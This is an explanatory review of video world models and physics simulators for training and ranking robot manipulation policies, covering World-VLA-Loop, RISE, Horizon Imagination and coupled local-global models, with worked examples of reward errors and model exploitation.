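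In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that existing video models such as NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2 often generated a successful attempt when given the actions from a failed one. Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so a model can learn that objects move whenever a gripper closes near them.

To fix this, World-VLA-Loop collected near misses, attempts that fail because the gripper is slightly out of position. It first trained the video model on 35,000 simulated clips of successes and failures from 23 tasks, then added about 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task.

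The model takes recent frames and the robot's next 24 actions, and generates the 24 frames that follow. A small extra network reads the generated latent frames and predicts a reward, $\hat r_t$, which should be 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The two parts train together on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \lambda \sum_t (\hat r_t - r_t)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward errors. To test the model, Liu and colleagues gave it real action sequences and checked whether the last generated frame showed the true outcome. On real-robot data it did so in 90% of cases. Without the reward network the figure fell to 80%, and without near misses it fell to 54%. Learning to predict success therefore improved the video too.

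The policy, OpenVLA-OFT, then practises in the model. It reads the generated frames, chooses 24 actions, and receives the next 24 frames. The learning algorithm, GRPO, doesn't need a critic. It runs eight attempts and compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the group's. In the standard version, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. With a 13.3% chance of success per attempt, all eight would fail in about a third of the groups.

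Liu and colleagues tested the policy on a robot arm with one fixed camera. They ran 30 physical trials per task at each stage.

| Task | Imitation only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Between rounds, they ran the improved policy on the real robot and added the recordings to the model's training data. A changed policy makes new kinds of mistakes, so a fixed model is likely to be least accurate in the situations the new policy reaches. In the first round, for example, the policy learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the model simulated that movement wrongly. After the model trained on the new recordings, the policy's movements became more precise.

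World-VLA-Loop closes the acting, learning and data loops, but it completed only two rounds of the data loop, whereas DayDreamer kept updating its much smaller model while the robot moved. Over both tasks, successes in 60 trials rose from 12 to 23 after the first round and 31 after the second. The overall rise is far more than chance would produce, but the eight extra successes in the second round could be luck. If the second gain is real, it came from the better model and not from longer practice, because the policy started each round from the same imitation-trained version. The experiment did not include a policy that only imitated the successful new recordings, which would have taken less work.

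### When the success signal is wrong

The reward network agreed with the true outcome in 94% of test cases on the cup task and 78% on the cube task. These figures don't distinguish false negatives, which slow learning by leaving successes unrewarded, from false positives, which reward failures that the policy may then learn to repeat.

Suppose the network misclassifies one near miss as a success in the group of eight attempts above. That attempt's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, the same as for the two real successes, so training makes the faulty movement more likely.

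False positives matter most when the policy is still weak, because it produces more failures to misjudge. If errors are equally common among successes and failures, then for the policies trained only by imitation, about 29% of the rewarded attempts on the cup task and about 44% on the cube task would be failures. Liu and colleagues report only the overall agreement, so the true proportions could be higher or lower.

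Many developers instead ask a vision-language model to judge the generated video. Given the same videos, Qwen3-VL agreed with the true outcome in 84% of cases on the real-robot data. On two simulated tasks it agreed in 84% and 58% of cases, compared with 88% and 90% for the built-in reward network. Yet when Liu and colleagues trained policies with a judge from the same family, success on what appear to be the same two tasks rose from 73.9% on both to 93.9% and 88.0%. Policies trained with the built-in network reached 97.9% and 91.9%. A judge that is right 58% of the time can evidently still be useful, perhaps because many of its errors were missed successes or were too irregular for the policy to exploit.

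Newer video models still generate false successes. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes WorldOracle, a benchmark that gives seven leading models the starting images and actions from real robot recordings. In one case the real arm failed to touch a piece of fruit, but the generated gripper lifted it. Even a perfect success detector would not catch this error, because the generated video shows a successful grasp. On one dataset, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but only 45.4 for the object it was handling.

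### RISE: scoring a few seconds at a time

World-VLA-Loop has to simulate each attempt to the end to find out whether it succeeded. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring progress along the way. It uses a dynamics model to generate video from three cameras and a separate value model to estimate from the images how close the task is to completion.

The value model learns from two targets. The first is the fraction of the recording that has elapsed, so a frame halfway through a demonstration should score 0.5. This gives every frame a score, but the score tends to rise steadily even when something goes wrong. The second comes from temporal-difference learning, which trains each frame's value to match the discounted value of the next frame, with +1 at the end of a successful recording and −1 at the end of a failed one.

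The advantage of a proposed sequence of $H$ actions is the average value $V$ of the imagined frames minus the value of the current frame:

$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat o_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the current frame scores 0.50 and three imagined frames score 0.52, 0.56 and 0.60. The advantage is +0.06. If the robot instead carries a blue brick towards the yellow bin, the scores might be 0.52, 0.44 and 0.36, and the advantage would be −0.06.

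RISE divides these advantages into ten levels and gives the policy a level as an extra input. During practice, the policy receives the top level and proposes actions, and the two models determine the actions' actual level. Training then teaches the policy to produce those actions when it receives their actual level. The policy can therefore learn from poor actions without learning to produce them when it receives the top level.

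Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded situation and contains at most two consecutive action sequences, which last a little over three seconds at the robot's control rate. The policy chooses the second sequence in response to generated images, so the acting loop is closed, but only briefly. The learning loop is also closed, but the data loop stays open because Yang and colleagues freeze both models before practice begins and do not update them with the improved policy's real attempts.

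They tested RISE on a two-armed robot, with 20 trials per task. The starting policy was π0.5, fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrations only | RECAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort bricks from a moving conveyor | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Pack and zip a backpack | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| Put a cup in a box and close it | 35% | 60% | 95% |

RECAP is the most informative baseline. Like RISE, it labels recorded actions with advantages and learns from failed attempts, and RISE's first stage largely follows it, but RECAP doesn't train on imagined experience. Practice in the model therefore probably accounts for most of the 23-success difference (out of 60 trials) between the last two columns. Yang and colleagues trained RECAP for another 50,000 steps, and its success rate stayed between 30% and 50%.

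RISE still used a lot of real data, about 3,000 to 3,700 recorded episodes per task. The recordings also had to stay in the training mix during practice. In one comparison on brick sorting, success peaked at 50% when 60% of the training data were recorded, and fell to 5% when only 10% were.

Other tests on the same task show which parts of the method mattered. Success was 35% without any imagined experience and 40% when the policy could try new actions from recorded situations. The full method, which also uses imagined situations, reached 70%. MBPO, by contrast, got much of its benefit from single imagined steps. Each version here had only 20 trials, too few to be sure how large the difference is. The full method scored 85% in the main results, but that gap is three trials and could be chance.

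Removing temporal-difference learning cut the success rate to 35%. The robot still picked up and placed bricks as reliably as before, but its sorting accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. We would expect this from a policy rewarded for apparent progress, regardless of which bin the brick went into.

Visual scores were also misleading for the dynamics model. Yang and colleagues pretrained it on batches drawn from only a few tasks, so that each batch showed many different actions in similar scenes. An otherwise identical model trained on ordinary mixed batches had a better Fréchet Video Distance on the three tasks, 61 against 67. But it predicted motion less accurately, and the policy trained in it succeeded in only 40% of brick-sorting trials.

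RISE's rollouts are short, and events after they end affect the policy only through the value model's score, as with Dreamer's critic. If the improved policy gets into a situation well outside the recordings, it can't practise there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the video model can still generate impossible events in rare situations.

### Making imagined frames cheaper

A large video model can be too slow to train a policy in. Yang and colleagues report that Cosmos takes more than ten minutes to generate 25 time steps from several cameras, while Genie Envisioner, the generator they chose, takes less than two seconds. Preparing the dynamics model still took seven days on 16 H100 GPUs, plus another three days per task on eight. In World-VLA-Loop, generating a batch of 24-frame clips takes about six seconds, and a full training session takes 25 to 35 hours.

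Part of the delay arises because a diffusion model normally has to finish one frame, then wait for the policy to choose an action, before it can start the next. *Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) removes noise from several future frames at once, keeping nearer frames less noisy than distant ones. The policy chooses provisional actions from the noisy frames and revises them as the frames become clearer.

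Policies usually choose actions at random, so if the policy drew a new action at every denoising step, the later frames would keep changing to match. Cohen and colleagues therefore keep the same random numbers throughout. With two actions, for example, a random number of 0.55 could mean that the policy goes left whenever the probability of left is above 0.55. If that probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7 as the frame clears, the action stays the same. With a new draw at each step, the action would switch between left and right more than 40% of the time.

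The setting that uses the least compute produces 32 frames in 16 denoising steps. Each step works on about six frames, and each frame is finished after two or three steps. On four Atari games and four 3D games, agents trained this way did as well as agents trained with 32 steps, and an Atari run took about 19 hours instead of 27. Returning to fresh random draws reduced performance substantially.

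But the method works only with a fixed list of actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, whereas a robot arm's movements vary continuously. Cohen and colleagues did not test it on robots.

Another way to save computation is to learn more from each imagined frame. GRPO and PPO learn only from which actions scored well, so they need many attempts. Backpropagating through the model, as the first Dreamer did, gives more information per attempt but is impractical with a large diffusion model. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, found that backpropagating through a single 16-step sequence took 1.5 seconds and 45.6 gigabytes of memory. Their training runs 128 sequences in parallel, so this step alone would need 128 H100s.

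Their solution uses two models. A large "global" diffusion model generates each frame. A small "local" model, with the same design as DreamerV3's, encodes that frame into a latent state $s_t$ and supplies only the derivatives:

$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta} \approx \frac{\partial f_{\text{local}}}{\partial s}\,\frac{ds_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial f_{\text{local}}}{\partial a}\,\frac{da_t}{d\theta}$$

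Here $f_{\text{local}}$ is the small model's prediction, $a_t$ is the action and $\theta$ are the policy's parameters. The small model only has to accurately predict the effect of small changes around the situation that the large model has generated, not a whole rollout.

The thermostat example shows why this helps. Suppose the heater's power is adjustable, the room is at 19 degrees, the target is 20, and the policy chooses full power. The large model correctly predicts 21 degrees. The small model predicts only 19.5, but it correctly predicts that more power makes the room warmer. Training on the small model alone would push the policy to heat more, because 19.5 is below the target. Applying the small model's derivative at the large model's prediction of 21 degrees correctly pushes the policy to heat less.

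The calculation took 59 milliseconds and used 3.6 gigabytes for all 128 sequences when the small model supplied the derivatives. Amigo and colleagues trained policies from scratch, without imitation, and ran ten trials on each of three real robots.

| Task | Robot data | Coupled models | PPO in the large model | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes a T-shaped block into position | 4 hours | 9/10 | 1/10 | – |
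| Four-legged robot pushes a cube into a goal | 12 hours | 9/10 | 4/10 | 6/10 |
| Humanoid grasps and lifts a box | 20.9 hours | 8/10 | 1/10 | 7/10 |

Policies trained only in the small model failed every trial. The coupled method clearly beat PPO, but the evidence that it beats imitation is weak. On the humanoid, the difference is one trial. On the cube task, the cube never fully entered the goal, so the six imitation successes were attempts that brought it close.

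The humanoid's policy also exploited the large model. In some rollouts the box teleported into the robot's hand, and in others the hand pulled the box towards it from a distance. Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the model. They did this seven times and collected 4.4 hours of data. Optimizing the policy for high rewards exposed errors that ordinary recordings had not corrected. However, this method requires a physical robot to carry out movements that someone already suspects are wrong, which may be acceptable with a light box but not near people.

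### Ranking policies inside a video model

A video model used to choose between policies only has to put them in the right order. Let $p$ be a policy's true success rate, $f$ the share of its failures that look like successes in the model, and $n$ the share of its successes that look like failures. Its apparent success rate is

$$\hat p = f + (1 - n - f)\,p$$

If $f$ and $n$ are both 22% for every policy, true rates of 40.0% and 53.3% appear as 44.4% and 51.8%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from about 13 points to about 7, so it takes more imagined trials to detect.

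The model can rank two policies in the wrong order if one policy's failures look like successes more often than the other's. Suppose policy A succeeds 50% of the time and 10% of its failures look like successes, while policy B succeeds 40% of the time and 40% of its failures look like successes. If every real success is counted correctly, A appears to succeed 55% of the time and B 64%. A policy trained inside the same model is especially likely to have failures that look like successes, because training rewarded them.

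The direct evidence from real trials is encouraging but slight. In World-VLA-Loop, success rose during training on both real tasks, inside the model and on the robot. In Amigo and colleagues' experiments, the coupled method learned faster than PPO inside the large model and then beat it on all three robots. But most of those differences were large, such as eight successes against one, and a model that predicts them correctly could still misrank two policies of similar quality. Shang and colleagues compared more similar policies, but checked the rankings only against a simulator. None of these studies measured the rank correlation between imagined and real success over a large set of policies.

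Long tasks are harder to evaluate. O'Shei reports that Cosmos 3 scored 54.0 for visual fidelity over the first thirty seconds of an episode but 26.6 over complete episodes. GE-Sim 2.0's score fell less, from 73.9 to 63.3. World-VLA-Loop's videos become too blurred for accurate rewards after about 300 frames, so Liu and colleagues left out a set of longer tasks.

### Physics simulators built from real scenes

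Some researchers expect traditional physics simulators to prevail over video models. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" in rebuilding real tasks in these simulators, training policies there, and transferring them to robots. He compares robotics with language models, which first learned by imitation and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning in well-defined environments. He thinks robots need similar environments and that physics simulators can provide them.

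Unlike the video models above, a physics simulator calculates contact from shapes and forces, so a gripper that misses a piece of fruit can't lift it. It also records where every object is, which makes success easy to check, and its images don't blur after 300 frames.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) presents early results from such a system. The company captures a real task, rebuilds it as an interactive simulation, and then varies the objects, lighting, physics and camera positions. It reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations work on physical robots for hours, and that simulated tests predict which policies will do better in reality. The claim of "zero real-world training data" applies to the policy, since the company uses recordings and demonstrations of the real task to build the simulation. The system also uses generative models to help create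 the simulated worlds, so it is not purely traditional.

Simulators also make errors. World Labs notes that an object's weight and friction may be uncertain, and that cables and packaging bend in ways that simple models don't capture. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the policy without changes, but that this approach works less well for many other tasks. Amigo and colleagues say this is because walking mostly requires a model of the robot's own body, while handling things also requires a model of whatever the robot touches, such as a bag of gravel or a T-shirt. A video model can learn from recordings how a T-shirt folds, without anyone writing equations for cloth.

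The closest matched comparison comes from World-VLA-Loop's experiments on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. Over six tasks, imitation alone gave an average success rate of 82.9%, and practice in the video model raised this to 95.7%. Practice in the LIBERO simulator itself gave an average of 98.6%, although that figure covers more tasks. The video model therefore gave roughly four fifths of the improvement that the simulator did, slightly more than the best models in Jin and colleagues' tests. But the simulator had an unfair advantage because it was also the test environment and so contained no errors, whereas a simulation of a real kitchen would contain some.

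The published results on physical robots don't allow a fair comparison. The robot arm in World-VLA-Loop and the four-legged robot in Amigo and colleagues' work both push cubes, but their bodies, goals and amounts of data differ. RISE and World Labs both use two-armed robots to pack boxes. World Labs demonstrates its simulation of that task by replaying one action sequence in the simulation and on the robot, and the results match closely. This open-loop test doesn't show how accurate the simulation would be for the new actions a policy tries as it learns.
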